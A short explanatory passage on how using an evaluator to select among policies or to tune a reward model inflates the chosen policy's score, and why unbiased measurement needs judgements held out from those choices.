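Using the evaluator to choose between policies also makes it less reliable. Suppose 10 versions of a policy are equally good, and the evaluator's errors in their average scores are independent, with a typical size of 0.1. The version with the highest score will look about 0.15 better than it is. With 100 versions, it will look about 0.25 better. A similar bias arises when a designer keeps adjusting the reward model until the evaluator's scores are good enough, because each adjustment lets the evaluator's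 errors influence training. An unbiased measure of the final policy requires judgements that did not influence any of these choices.
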